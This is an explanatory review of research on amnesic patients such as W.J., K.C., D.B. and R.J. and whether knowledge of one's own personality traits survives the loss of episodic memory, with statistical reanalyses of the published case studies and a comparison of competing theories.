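Healthy adults have both trait summaries and memories of many of the episodes those summaries are based on. Klein and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on D.B. that this makes it hard to show that someone used one and not the other. When no priming appears, a supporter of the exemplar model can always propose that people retrieved episodes too faintly for the test to detect. When priming does appear, a supporter of summaries can say that people retrieved the episodes only to back up an answer they already had. The researchers conclude that no experiment on people with normal memory can rule out either class of models.

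The timing results favour the mixed model that Sherman and Klein adopt. People judge unfamiliar individuals from particular acts and familiar ones from summaries, and they may draw on both at once. *The ERP correlates of self-knowledge*, a study of the brain's electrical responses, notes that some theorists treat semantic and episodic memory as opposite ends of a continuum rather than as sharply separate. It examines which end judgements of one's past, present and future traits are closer to.

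A mixed model describes how people usually judge their traits, but not whether they could do so from summaries alone. Reaction times can't show this while people can still recall specific episodes, so Klein and his colleagues studied patients who had lost access to those memories.

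## Single patients who know their traits but recall no episodes

If the exemplar model is right, a patient who recalls nothing of her past could only guess at her own traits, choose flattering words or describe people in general. The summary model implies that she should judge her traits about as well as anyone else.

### W.J., with and without her memories

W.J., the student with temporary amnesia, hit her head in a fall during the first week of her second term at college. Five days later, the gap in her memory covered her whole first term. She still knew facts about that term, such as which classes she had taken and who her teachers and friends were. But she could not remember sitting in any particular class or doing anything with any particular friend.

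Klein and colleagues tested W.J.'s memory loss with Galton's cue-word test. When she could choose events from any period, she recalled one from the past year and none from the past six months. To check whether she simply preferred older memories, the testers repeated the words and asked only for events from the past six months. W.J. recalled none, while three healthy students produced a memory for 96 per cent of the words. Klein, Cosmides and colleagues (2002), in *Is there something special about the self?*, give the gap as twelve months, which fits the single event she recalled from the past year.

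In the same week, W.J. rated how well 80 adjectives had described her since she arrived at college, and her boyfriend rated her on the same list. Four weeks later, with her memory back, she rated her college self again. Her two sets of ratings correlated .74, compared with .78 for two healthy women over the same interval. Her first set correlated .65 with her boyfriend's ratings, the same as for the two control couples. She accepted 19 unflattering adjectives, such as *boring* and *undependable*, and rejected eight flattering ones, such as *sociable* and *polite*, so she had not just picked flattering words.

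W.J.'s case is unusual because she rated her personality both with and without her episodic memories. If a patient's memory never returns, we can't know whether he would rate himself differently with it. When W.J. regained her memories of a whole term, her ratings changed about as much as the healthy women's did over four weeks. This is more surprising given the timing experiments, in which students two months into college seemed to recall particular incidents when they judged their college selves. If W.J. normally did that too, she could still rate herself without it while she was amnesic.

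The main objection is that she still remembered much of her life before college, though with gaps going back about four years. Few people change completely in one term, so she could have recalled how she behaved at school and assumed that she was still the same. Her boyfriend's agreement doesn't rule this out, because they had been a couple for three and a half years and he knew her mostly from before college.

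Klein and colleagues had anticipated this and also asked her, during the amnesia, to rate herself as she had been in high school. If she had used her high-school self as a stand-in for her college self, those ratings should have matched her later college ratings as well as her first college ratings did. They correlated .53 with the later ratings, whereas her first college ratings correlated .74. The researchers concluded that W.J. knew something about her college self that she could not have taken from her knowledge of herself in high school.

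This reply is only partly convincing. A correlation of .53 is moderate, so W.J. could have reached a fair amount of agreement from older knowledge alone. The difference between .53 and .74 is statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test gives a probability of about .09, above the usual threshold of .05. W.J. could also have started from her high-school self and adjusted it for how she thought college changes people, and some of those guesses would have been right. Klein and colleagues accept that she may have relied on older memories, and add that the trait words might have brought back episodes that the cue words had missed.

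### K.C. and the correction for chance

K.C.'s amnesia covered his whole life, so he had no older memories of events from which to judge his traits. According to Klein and colleagues, Tulving found that when K.C. was asked about his traits twice, he gave the same answer for 78 per cent of them and agreed with his mother on 73 per cent.

To correct these percentages for chance, we have to assume how many adjectives K.C. and his mother endorsed. For the table, we assume that every answer was yes or no, and that K.C. said yes equally often on both occasions and as often as his mother did.

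| Share of adjectives endorsed | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa, K.C. with himself | Kappa, K.C. with his mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 60% | 52% | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.31 | 0.16 |

At 60 per cent, K.C. and his mother agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.44. Noise in their answers would account for much of the gap from perfect agreement. If his mother answered as consistently as he did, their kappa would have been only about 0.54 even if they had held identical opinions of him. At 80 per cent, however, they agreed only a little better than chance. The figures therefore support some self-knowledge under most reasonable assumptions, but they don't establish how much he had.

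K.C. and his mother may also have agreed partly because both favored flattering words, and the percentages can't rule this out. Because K.C.'s personality changed after the accident, his mother's answers depended on which period she had in mind. K.C.'s case answers the objection about older memories, but his self-knowledge was measured more crudely than W.J.'s.

### D.B., whose general knowledge was damaged too

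D.B. had a memory loss like K.C.'s and was tested with a finer measure. Klein and colleagues tested him about two months after his heart attack, when he was living in his daughter's care. He recalled nothing on the cue-word test or when they asked him directly for events from his childhood, early adulthood and recent years.

His factual knowledge had suffered less, and his answers about his own life were worst for the most recent period. When he had a minute each to name animals, fruits, furniture and girls' names, he averaged about nine per category, compared with 14 for the two healthy controls. On a test of historical events, he earned three of a possible six points before a medical problem ended the session, while both controls got full marks.

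This damage allowed a new test of whether trait self-knowledge is part of general factual knowledge. W.J.'s factual knowledge was intact and K.C.'s was fairly good, so either could have known their traits as ordinary facts. If trait self-knowledge is part of general factual knowledge, D.B. should have judged himself less accurately than healthy people judge themselves. D.B. and the controls rated themselves and their adult children on the 60 adjectives, and the children also rated themselves. The table gives the correlations.

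| Ratings compared | D.B. | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Self-ratings, one week apart | .69 | .74 |
| Self-ratings and own child's ratings of the parent | .64 | .62 |
| Self-ratings and the control children's ratings of their own parents | .30 | – |
| Ratings of own child, one week apart | .58 | .90 |
| Ratings of own child and the child's self-ratings | .23 | .61 |

D.B. rated himself about as consistently as the controls did, and his self-ratings matched his daughter's ratings of him as closely as the controls' self-ratings matched their children's ratings of them. He also said that 14 words with negative connotations, such as *prejudiced* and *ungrateful*, described him at least somewhat.

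We can work out how precise the .64 is. Correlations can't exceed 1, so their sampling error is lopsided, and statisticians first convert them to a scale on which it is roughly symmetrical:

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)] = ½ ln(1.64 / 0.36) ≈ 0.758

On the Fisher z scale, the standard error depends only on the number of traits. With 60 traits, it is 1/√(60 − 3), or about 0.132. The 95 per cent interval is 0.758 ± 1.96 × 0.132, or 0.499 to 1.018, which corresponds to correlations of .46 to .77. Allowing for related adjectives would make the interval somewhat wider.

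This calculation treats the 60 adjectives as the sample. The interval shows how much the correlation might have varied if D.B. and his daughter had rated a different 60 words, and it makes a true correlation of zero very unlikely. It doesn't show how well another amnesic patient and his daughter would agree, because Klein and colleagues tested only one patient. Using 600 adjectives would have made the interval much narrower without removing this limitation.

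The most informative part of the study is D.B.'s ratings of his daughter, whom he had known for 48 years. They correlated only .23 with her self-ratings, which suggests that his own self-ratings did not come from a general ability to judge people he knew well, though several other amnesic patients have kept their knowledge of what other people are like. The task cannot have been too hard, since the controls reached .61. Noise doesn't explain the low correlation either. If his daughter rated herself as reliably as the controls rated themselves, she and D.B. could have correlated about .66 (the square root of .58 × .74) by holding the same opinion of her.

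This comparison rules out several simple explanations of his good self-ratings. He used the same adjectives and the same four answer options both times. If the task were easy for anyone, or if he had chosen words that suit most people, he should have rated his daughter well too. The comparison assumes that he once knew her character as well as other parents know their children's, which nobody had measured before his heart attack. It also assumes that she saw herself accurately. If her view of herself differed greatly from how others saw her, even a healthy father would have scored badly.

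The memory tests upset D.B. so much that the testers sometimes had to stop and let him recover, but he seemed to enjoy rating his traits. He occasionally explained a rating without being asked, for example by remarking that he always tried to be considerate to others. In these remarks he only generalised, and never mentioned an occasion when he or anyone else had behaved that way. One would expect this if he was relying on trait summaries, but it is only suggestive, since people with normal memories often explain themselves in the same way.

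### R.J., who may never have had the memories

W.J., K.C. and D.B. had spent years with normal episodic memory before they lost it, so they could have built their trait summaries from remembered episodes and kept the summaries afterwards. Testing a patient who had never been able to recall episodes would show whether people need such memories to form the summaries.

Klein and colleagues describe a possible case, R.J., a 21-year-old man with autism. He did about as badly as people with classic amnesia on the cue-word test and other tests of recall. The researchers think he probably never acquired the ability to recall events normally, because autism affects development from early childhood. His self-ratings correlated .56 with his mother's ratings of him, compared with .50 for healthy sons and their mothers. They also correlated .49 with ratings by one of his teachers.

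R.J.'s accuracy is better supported than K.C.'s or D.B.'s in one respect, because his teacher rated him, while K.C. and D.B. each had only one informant, a family member. The evidence about R.J.'s memory is weaker. His recall was severely impaired but not completely lost, and the claim that he never had normal episodic memory is inferred from the nature of autism.

### Describing oneself in one's own words

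Rating scales supply the words, so a patient might recognise *stubborn* as a good description without being able to think of it unprompted. In *Autobiographical memory and amnesia*, Rathbone, Moulin and Conway let a patient, P.J.M., choose her own terms. She was an academic who had a serious bicycle accident at 35 and lost her memory of roughly the preceding 18 months, when she had given birth to her second child and moved house.

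The researchers asked P.J.M. to complete four sentences beginning "I am". She wrote that she was a mum, active, academic and the survivor of an accident. They then asked for eight memories connected with each description. Healthy people usually produce all 32. She produced 15, most of them facts or repeated activities. For instance, she knew which cave she had first explored as a student and that her future husband had been on the trip, but she could describe nothing of the trip itself. She told the researchers that she could offer facts but no memories.

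She completed 12 of the 20 sentences in a longer version. Some described roles or interests, such as being a geologist or a caver, and others described traits, such as being a worrier and a lovely person. The researchers note that she did this at home in her own time, whereas their control participants had an experimenter in the room, which may have encouraged them to finish.

P.J.M. also dated her memories and gave the age at which each description had become an important part of who she was. Healthy people's memories tend to cluster around that age, and so did hers, although hers were mostly facts. For example, she said *academic* became important at 26, and the facts she gave were mostly from the years around then. Rathbone and colleagues infer that facts can support a person's view of herself when episodes are missing. The clustering is weaker evidence for this than it looks, however,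 because anyone who lists facts about being an academic will mention the years when she was one, whatever role those facts play in her sense of who she is.

P.J.M. is a weaker test than D.B. of whether people need episodic memories to know their traits, because she still had some. Of the 13 memories she gave in response to 20 cue words, three were of specific events, and she scored 13 of 27 points for recalling incidents from her life on a standard interview. Rathbone and colleagues also did not ask her husband whether she was a worrier, so her descriptions show what she believed about herself, but their accuracy is untested.

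Many of her self-descriptions were also roles, which a person can learn from a single fact. Early in her recovery, P.J.M. did not know that her baby daughter was hers and took her for a family friend. She later learned that the baby was hers and called herself a mother of two, although she did not remember the birth. A patient cannot learn that she is a worrier in quite the same way, because that takes a judgement about how she generally behaves.

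Rathbone and colleagues also mention Clive Wearing, a musician with far more severe amnesia, whose conscious memory lasted no more than a couple of minutes. He grew irritated by simple questions about musical pitch and protested that he was a world-famous musician. He too was stating a role, but he did so unprompted, when he could remember almost nothing of his life.

### What one patient can prove

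In neuropsychology, a dissociation occurs when brain damage destroys one ability and leaves another intact. Klein and Gangi use such patterns to argue that the self consists of several separable kinds of knowledge and experience. A single patient can be enough for the first step of the argument. If one man who can't recall any episodes from his past can judge his own traits accurately, people don't need to recall episodes to do it.

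More patients would add little to that step, which depends on how good the one case is. The patient must have no usable episodes, and his ratings must come from knowledge of himself. W.J.'s older memories therefore matter a great deal, and the comparisons of D.B. with the other families and with his daughter make his case stronger than the .64 correlation alone would.

Even in a good case, a patient with a single damaged memory system might still be able to rate traits but not recall events, because rating traits is easier. D.B.'s poor ratings of his daughter count against this explanation, because rating her was no harder than rating himself. Stronger evidence would come from a patient with the opposite pattern, who could recall her life but not judge her traits. Klein and colleagues raised this possibility in 1996 and noted that nobody had tested it. Together the two patients would form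 a double dissociation, which differences in difficulty cannot easily explain, because each patient would succeed at the task the other failed.

A dissociation also doesn't show what the patient uses instead of episodic memory. As Klein and colleagues observe, people who don't need episodic memory to judge their traits don't necessarily use semantic memory.

Single cases also cannot show how common preserved self-knowledge is among people with amnesia. Researchers choose patients who can follow the instructions and whose deficits are unusually clear, and erratic ratings would be harder to interpret and probably harder to publish. Even if W.J., K.C., D.B. and R.J. had been a random sample and all four had intact self-knowledge, that result would be compatible with a true rate as low as 40 per cent.

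The claim that D.B. is normal has a further problem, because it rests on two controls. To decide whether a patient falls outside the normal range, we need to know how much healthy people differ from one another, and two people provide almost no information about that. A standard test divides the gap between the patient and the controls by the controls' spread, with an allowance for their number, *n*:

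*t* = (patient's score − controls' mean) / (controls' standard deviation × √(1 + 1/*n*))

With two controls, the absolute value of *t* has to exceed 12.7 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. D.B. would have needed to score more than 15 standard deviations below the controls' average to count as impaired, so the lack of a significant difference means very little. The European samples of Allik and colleagues provide a more reliable comparison, though they answered a different questionnaire. D.B.'s agreement of .64 compares well with their average of .57.

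D.B. had only one informant, his daughter, and a larger control group would not make up for that. The two had had decades to settle on a shared picture of him, and she may have told him many times that he was considerate or stubborn. He could have retained her opinion as a fact about himself and repeated it to the testers. He would then still have judged his traits without recalling any episodes, but his knowledge would have come from her rather than from observing his own behaviour.

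## What kind of memory holds knowledge of one's traits

Trait self-knowledge can survive damage to general knowledge as well as to episodic memory. It did in both D.B. and K.R., the woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease. Klein, Cosmides and Costabile (2003) report that K.R. could not name a pencil or a battery but still knew what her personality had been before the illness.

So either semantic memory has parts that can fail separately, or these patients were judging themselves without consulting memory at all.

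### Four kinds of personal knowledge

In 2012, Louis Renoult and colleagues divided personal semantic memory into four kinds, each of which shares features with both general knowledge and episodic memory. They argued that many early accounts were too simple because they treated personal semantic memory as ordinary semantic memory about oneself.

| Kind | Example | Like general knowledge | Like episodic memory |
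|---|---|---|---|
| Autobiographical facts | "I went to school in Leeds" | One can know it without recalling any school day | It concerns one's own life, often with a place or date |
| Repeated events | "On Sundays we ate at my grandmother's" | It blends many occasions and belongs to no single one | It brings a scene to mind |
| Self-knowledge | "I am stubborn" | It is abstract and has no time or place | It concerns oneself |
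| Concepts tied to personal memories | A singer one once saw live | Anyone can know the facts about the singer | Thinking of her brings back the concert |

Self-knowledge, including knowledge of one's traits, is more a matter of opinion than autobiographical facts are. No document can establish whether someone is stubborn in the way a school register can establish where she was a pupil.

Tanguay, Palombo and colleagues (2023) write in *The shared and unique neural correlates* that amnesic patients often lose memory for repeated events along with single events, but usually keep personal facts better. To compare these kinds of memory directly, they scanned the brains of 48 healthy people as they judged whether closely matched statements were true. In the researchers' example, someone might know that yoga is relaxing, know that she is good at it, know her usual gym routine, or remember arriving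 late for last weekend's class.

All four kinds of statement engaged the same broad network. Its activity was lowest for general facts, higher for autobiographical facts, higher still for repeated events, and highest for single events. A separate group of 106 unscanned people reported increasing visual detail in the same order.

Tanguay and colleagues also tested whether activity rose evenly across the four kinds of memory or jumped between facts and events. Both patterns fitted, accounting for 49 and 51 per cent of the explained relationship between memory type and brain activity. The test was unlikely to favour one over the other because the numbers representing the even rise (−3, −1, 1, 3) and the jump (−1, −1, 1, 1) correlate at .89.

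The statements did not cover traits, and we can't assume that traits behave like autobiographical facts. *Brain connectivity patterns associated with individual differences* notes that even retrieving knowledge of one's own traits may involve episodic processes, depending on the task. Each kind of memory can also fall at different points between general knowledge and episodes. In *Similarity is associated with where repeated-event memories fall on the semantic–episodic continuum*, Bontkes, Palombo and Rubínová (2025) link where the memory of a repeated event falls to how similar the occasions were.

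### What patients can offer in support of a trait

Studying patients with medial temporal lobe damage is a more direct way to separate traits from other personal facts. *Personal semantic memory* (Grilli and Verfaellie, 2014) reviewed research on patients with stable amnesia from such damage. It concluded that people need this region to retrieve autobiographical facts, though less than they need it for episodes, and do not need it to retrieve their traits and roles.

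They explain the difference by how closely the knowledge is tied to experience. Experience-near knowledge keeps some connection to a time, place or event, as when a man knows he used to fish with his uncle at a certain lake. Experience-far knowledge is abstract, as when he knows he is patient. On their account, the medial temporal lobe helps retrieve experience-near knowledge, while the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, stores experience-far knowledge.

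*Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* describes Jon, a man who has had amnesia since early life. He remembers a few events of his life but knows many others only as facts. When researchers reminded him of both kinds of events in a scanner, his hippocampus was more active for the ones he remembered than for the ones he only knew about.

In 2015, Grilli and Verfaellie published an experiment with eight amnesic patients and 12 healthy people. Each participant completed eight sentences beginning "I am" and ranked them. For each of the four highest-ranked sentences, they explained why it was true of them and then tried to recall six specific events connected with it.

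Both groups explained their self-descriptions mainly from personal semantic memory, not from episodes. Healthy people apparently don't use particular events to justify a self-description, even though they remember plenty. When the experimenters asked for events, the healthy participants mostly produced them and the patients did not. But the patients also gave fewer personal facts in their explanations, and the shortfall was greater for traits than for roles.

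*Matthew Dennis Grilli*, a page by the BIO5 research institute about one of the two researchers, summarises a further analysis of the same answers, in which the patients produced fewer experience-near facts than the healthy participants. This may explain why traits suffered more than roles. A man can support "I am a teacher" with the name of his school and the subject he taught, but to support "I am generous" he would naturally mention things he used to do, such as driving a neighbour to hospital every Friday, which medial temporal damage makes inaccessible to memory.

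Being old doesn't seem to protect experience-near memories from amnesia. *Evidence of Impaired Remote Experience-near Semantic Memory in Medial Temporal Lobe Amnesia* compared four amnesic patients with eight healthy people, using both current concepts and ones that had long been dormant in their lives. The patients produced fewer experience-near memories for both kinds of concept.

A patient may therefore still believe that he is generous but lose much of his ability to give reasons for that belief. This is consistent with a stored summary of the trait, which he can retrieve without the evidence behind it. The experimenters only counted the reasons patients gave, so the finding doesn't establish that the summary is true.

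Damage elsewhere in the temporal lobe can also impair knowledge of abstract facts about one's life while sparing knowledge of one's traits. *The contribution of the left anterior ventrolateral temporal lobe* describes MK, who had damage towards the front of the left temporal lobe, and DW, who had damage towards the front of the right. Both had impaired episodic memory. MK still had normal knowledge of personal traits but had trouble with experience-far (more abstract) facts about life history and with knowledge of unique things outside it, a category that includes famous people. DW retained knowledge of both traits and experience-far facts. MK's case is important because the autobiographical facts were impaired despite being abstract.

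Trait self-knowledge is not always fully preserved in amnesia. Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues (2023), in *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory*, tested S.G., who had lost memories of his past after his brain was deprived of oxygen. He was less certain than usual about his own traits. His case suggests that losing one's past can make someone less sure of their traits even when they still have an opinion about them. It doesn't show that his opinions were wrong.

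### Accurate about himself, wrong about lemons

R.J., the young man with autism, agreed with his mother and a teacher about his own traits. Klein and colleagues then tested whether he also had normal knowledge of the world. They asked him 26 simple questions about animals, objects and foods, such as whether a horse is a large animal. He could answer "not at all", "somewhat" or "definitely". Because his IQ was 63, the researchers compared him with three healthy boys aged about eleven and a half, which was close to his mental age.

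The boys' answers correlated between .78 and .81 with one another, while R.J.'s correlated between .18 and .33 with theirs. He answered that a lemon is definitely sweet and that a cow is not at all large. His answers about foods correlated negatively with the boys', although there were only six food questions.

He wasn't guessing, because when he answered the same questions in a different order three weeks later, his two sets of answers correlated at .77. The three-point scale wasn't the problem either, since he had coped normally with a trait questionnaire in the same format. He seems to have held stable but unusual beliefs about ordinary things.

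Because R.J.'s difficulties go back to infancy, Klein and colleagues infer that people learn about their own personality through a different process from the one they use to learn about animals, objects and food. They also infer that autism had left the process for learning about personality intact in R.J.

They argue that much general knowledge comes from what other people say, and a listener has to keep track of who believes what. Someone who cannot do this may store jokes, lies and mistakes as if they were true, and over the years his knowledge of the world will come to differ from everyone else's. If people don't need this skill to learn their own traits, R.J. could have learned his normally. This explanation fits beavers, which he may only have heard about, better than lemons, which he had probably tasted.

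The gap between R.J.'s two kinds of knowledge is also less certain than it looks. His trait ratings correlated .56 with his mother's, and his answers about the world correlated .24 on average with the boys'. Klein and colleagues describe the two questionnaires as having the same number of questions. With 26 answers behind each correlation, the Fisher method gives:

*z* difference = (0.633 − 0.246) / √(1/23 + 1/23) ≈ 1.31

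A difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. Comparing him with other people gives better evidence. He agreed with his mother about as closely as healthy sons did with theirs, but his answers about cows and lemons were far from the healthy boys' answers, a statistically significant difference. Still, agreement about traits is modest in everyone, so an impaired person can more easily look normal on that test than on one where healthy boys reach .80.

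Semantic dementia should be a stronger test, because it progressively destroys people's knowledge of words, objects and concepts. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* (Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues, 2016) discusses a 2012 experiment by Duval and colleagues in which patients with this disease rated their own traits. The patients could do the task, and their ratings were comparable to those of healthy people.

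Juskenaite and colleagues point out that because no relatives rated the patients, Duval's group could not conclude that the patients judged themselves accurately. The patients might just have chosen flattering words.

### Ordinary knowledge that survived

The simplest explanation is that knowledge of one's traits is ordinary factual knowledge, some of which survives brain damage better than the rest. Tulving thought K.C. knew his own traits in the same way he knew other facts about the world. D.B. had kept only some of his factual knowledge, and what he kept might have included knowledge of his own character.

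One reason to expect trait knowledge to survive amnesia is that people think about what they are like throughout their lives, and use those opinions whenever they decide whether they would enjoy a party or cope with a job. Another is that trait knowledge is very general. *Beyond the episodic–semantic continuum* describes the psychologist Fergus Craik's view that specific knowledge, such as a name, is as vulnerable to loss as the memory of a specific event. On that view, how general a memory is matters more than whether it is episodic or semantic. MK, who lost particular facts but kept trait knowledge, fits this well.

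This explanation fits judgements of other people less well. If knowledge of traits survives because it is general and familiar, D.B. should have judged his daughter well too, and he didn't. Perhaps he had thought about himself even more than about her, but nobody can now check this. K.R.'s case fits the explanation better, because she still seemed to know her daughter's traits as well as her own former ones.

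### A separate store for one's own traits

Klein and colleagues propose instead that semantic memory includes a specialised system for knowledge of one's own personality. They cite patients with brain damage who can no longer retrieve facts about animals but can still retrieve facts about objects, and others who show the reverse. Psychologists have taken such cases as evidence that semantic memory has separate parts for different subjects. Another part could hold knowledge of one's own traits, and D.B.'s brain damage may have spared it.

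In *Sameness and the self*, Klein (2014) also separates the memory system for one's traits from the system for facts about one's life. This separation would explain why D.B. forgot the names of his childhood friends but could say whether he was ungrateful. MK's pattern fits this separation too.

The comparison with animals and objects is inexact, however. Some patients have trouble with knowledge of animals but not objects, and others show the reverse, a double dissociation. D.B., R.J. and MK, however, all kept knowledge of their traits and had trouble with other knowledge. Knowledge of one's traits may therefore just be more resistant to damage.

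Klein and colleagues also argue from evolution. Chimpanzees and bonobos adjust their behaviour to the personalities of those around them, so the ability to learn about personality is probably much older than the ability to learn from what others say. This might explain why autism spared R.J.'s knowledge of himself. But the apes' ability concerns the personalities of others, so the argument supports a store for personality in general better than one reserved for the self. Such a store should cover the people one lives with, yet D.B. did badly at judging his own daughter.

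### Judging oneself without looking anything up

Both of these explanations assume that D.B. retrieved stored opinions about himself. Juskenaite and colleagues suggest that he might not have needed any. In what they call introspective computation, a person works out the answer on the spot:

1. He reads a trait word, such as *autonomous*.
2. He thinks of a situation that would reveal the trait, such as facing a problem he doesn't know how to solve.
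3. He notices how he is inclined to react, perhaps by trying to solve it himself before asking anyone.
4. He takes that inclination as typical of him and concludes that he is autonomous.

The proposal assumes that the goals and feelings that guide a person's everyday behaviour also guide his reaction to an imagined case. If amnesia spares them, a person with amnesia can consult them directly. He does not need to remember having solved a problem or to have a stored belief that he is autonomous.

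K.C. seems at first to be a counterexample, since he could not picture what he would be doing that afternoon. Juskenaite and colleagues answer that introspective computation needs only a brief sense of how one would feel or act, which working memory can support, and not a detailed scene with a time and place. This is plausible for *irritable*, since imagining a rude driver may be enough to cause brief annoyance. It is less plausible for *punctual*, because someone can feel strongly inclined to arrive on time and still be late every week.

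The proposal explains D.B.'s pattern. He could consult his own inclinations but not his daughter's, so he had to judge her from damaged memory. The proposal may also explain why W.J.'s ratings of her college self during the amnesia agreed with her later ones. The college term had ended only recently, and her inclinations might not have changed since. But introspective computation gives only present traits, so she would have needed some kind of memory to describe how she had been different in high school.

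Introspective computation is compatible even with the lack of priming in Klein and Loftus's experiments. If students judged their own kindness by noticing how they would react to someone in trouble, they would have had no reason to retrieve an occasion when they had been kind. But new college students judged their college selves faster after recalling a relevant incident, which is easier to explain if people use stored information about themselves at least some of the time. Juskenaite and colleagues allow for this, since they present introspective computation as one strategy among several.

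They also cite brain imaging, in which the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the front of the brain, is usually more active when people judge their own traits than when they judge someone else's. Since introspective computation works only for oneself, they suggest that this region supports it, though they acknowledge that this is speculation. The extra activity could also come from retrieving personal knowledge. Tanguay and colleagues cite earlier work in which autobiographical facts produced more activity in the left medial frontal cortex than general facts did.

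S.G. had lost his past, but he should still have been able to notice how he would react to a rude driver, so one might expect him to be as sure of his traits as anyone. He was unsure, which suggests that introspective computation alone may not give people their usual confidence about their traits, even if it gives them an answer.

### How to tell the explanations apart

All three explanations allow a patient with amnesia to judge his own personality accurately. They make different predictions about judgements of other people and about what happens when a patient's personality suddenly changes.

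| Explanation | Judging oneself | Judging someone familiar | Rating oneself soon after a personality change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary semantic memory, partly spared | Accurate if knowledge of one's traits is among what survived | Usually accurate too, if the person is equally familiar | Describes the former personality |
| Specialised store for one's own traits | Accurate even when other knowledge is badly damaged | Can fail separately | Describes the former personality until the store changes |
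| Introspective computation | Accurate if one's inclinations are stable and one can judge them | No help, so the patient must rely on memory | Describes the new personality at once |

A patient's judgements of other people can be evidence against the ordinary-memory explanation, as D.B.'s were, but they can't show whether self-knowledge comes from a specialised store or from introspective computation. Both explanations are consistent with D.B. knowing his own traits but misjudging his daughter's. A patient who judged both their own traits and other people's accurately wouldn't settle the question either, because a separate memory for other people's traits might have survived.

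Juskenaite and colleagues therefore propose testing patients shortly after a personality change, before they have had time to learn about it. A man who had recently gone from placid to short-tempered would not yet have the fact that he is short-tempered stored in memory. If he still rated himself as short-tempered, he would probably have worked it out from his present inclinations.

He might also fail for reasons unrelated to memory. He could correctly sense that he would shout at a slow waiter but think this reasonable, and so not call himself short-tempered. Juskenaite and colleagues accept that introspective computation gives accurate ratings only if a person understands how others would judge his behaviour. A correct rating would therefore strongly support their proposal, but a wrong one would be hard to interpret unless the researchers had also tested how he judged the same behaviour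 in someone else.

In 2016 they knew of no study that had tested patients this soon after a change, and none that had directly assessed introspective computation in people with amnesia. K.C.'s personality did change, but he rated himself more than ten years after his accident, so he had a long time to learn about his new personality.

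## Whether amnesic patients learn that their personality has changed

If a man's personality has stayed the same since his injury, his self-ratings can't show whether he has learned anything about himself since then. He may call himself a patient man because of how he is now or because of an opinion he formed twenty years ago, and he would be right either way. If his personality has changed, ratings that match the old one probably come from knowledge he had before the injury, while ratings that match the new one must come from something he learned afterwards or sensed when the researchers asked.

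This test needs an informant to rate the patient twice, once as he is now and once as he was. Only the traits that changed can show which set of ratings the patient's own answers match better. In an invented example, a mother answers yes or no to 100 adjectives for both periods, and her answers differ for 20 of them. Her son agrees with her on 64 of the other 80. Of the 20 that changed, his answers match her present ratings on 15 and her past ratings on five. He therefore agrees with her present ratings on 79 per cent of the list and with her past ratings on 69 per cent.

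The whole difference comes from those 20 adjectives. Someone answering them by tossing a coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 4 per cent of the time. If only ten adjectives had changed and he had given the new answer for eight of them, the figure would be about 11 per cent. The test is therefore weak when personality has changed only slightly, even if the list of adjectives is long.

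### K.C. after his accident

K.C. had been thrill-seeking and outgoing before his motorcycle accident. Afterwards, according to *Memory as Social Glue*, he was polite and friendly but rather tranquil and reserved, and he rarely started a conversation. More than ten years after the accident, he rated his own personality for Tulving. Juskenaite and colleagues report that his ratings were comparable to his mother's ratings of his present personality but not to her ratings of his past one.

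Klein and Gangi conclude that K.C. had acquired new knowledge of his personality, although he could not recall any of the behaviour it was presumably based on. He seemed to know that he had once been different, since he too described his former self as thrill-seeking and outgoing. He might have kept that knowledge from before the accident, or his family might have told him.

K.C. had learned much less about other parts of his life. In an interview about personal facts, he scored 16 of 21 points for his childhood, 13.5 for early adulthood and only 8 for recent life. D.A., another man with amnesia, scored 16 for recent life. Traits may be easier to learn than most facts because they show so often. K.C. could learn three-word sentences with enough widely spaced practice, and over ten years he had many chances to notice that he was quiet.

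He may also have heard about it from other people. Juskenaite and colleagues note that people base their views of themselves partly on what others tell them, directly or indirectly. Four of K.C.'s five close relationships were with family members, and he had made no new close friends in the three decades after his accident. Much of what he heard about himself would therefore have come from his family, including the mother whose ratings were the criterion. Learning her opinion of him in this way would still count as learning.

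### Seven patients who seemed stuck in the past

In *Who Are You?*, Garland and colleagues (2021) found the opposite pattern in seven people with severe anterograde amnesia from medial temporal lobe damage. The patients completed the 44-item Big Five Inventory five times over a year. It measures extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and other unpleasant feelings. Their caregivers also rated them.

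The patients' ratings were stable over the year but differed from their caregivers' ratings. The differences shrank when the caregivers rated the patients as they had been before the injury. Garland and colleagues suggest that the patients still saw themselves as they were before the injury. The researchers conclude that people can keep a stable sense of self without forming new declarative memories (memories of facts and events), but may need new ones to update it.

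The stability of the ratings makes it less likely that the patients were gradually learning that their personalities had changed. If they had been, their self-ratings should have moved towards their caregivers' view of them over the year. A year might be too short to detect very slow learning, though K.C. had more than ten years to learn.

A pattern across seven people doesn't establish that every one of them failed to update their self-knowledge; one or two may have updated it, as K.C. did. Even if all seven had failed, and were a random sample of such patients, the result would be compatible with as many as 41 per cent of similar patients being able to update. K.C. could therefore be unusual without contradicting the group's results.

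A case described by Grilli fits neither pattern. Strokes on both sides of the brain had caused extensive medial temporal damage, and the patient had lost both episodic memory and knowledge of the facts of his life. He had impaired knowledge of both his current traits and the traits he had before the strokes. So after this kind of damage, trait self-knowledge can be impaired in ways other than being out of date.

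### Differences in how the researchers measured personality

K.C. judged a list of adjectives, and Tulving counted how often his answers agreed with his mother's. The Big Five Inventory instead combines its items into five broad scores. The two methods can give different impressions of the same person. If ten adjectives in a list of 100 concerned being outgoing, a patient who was wrong about those ten but right about the rest would still agree with his informant on 90 per cent of the list, but his extraversion score would be badly wrong.

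That could make K.C. look more accurate than he was, but it doesn't explain why he agreed better with his mother's ratings of his present personality than with her ratings of his former one. Both comparisons depended on her judgement, so if he had been describing his former self, he should have matched her ratings of that self better.

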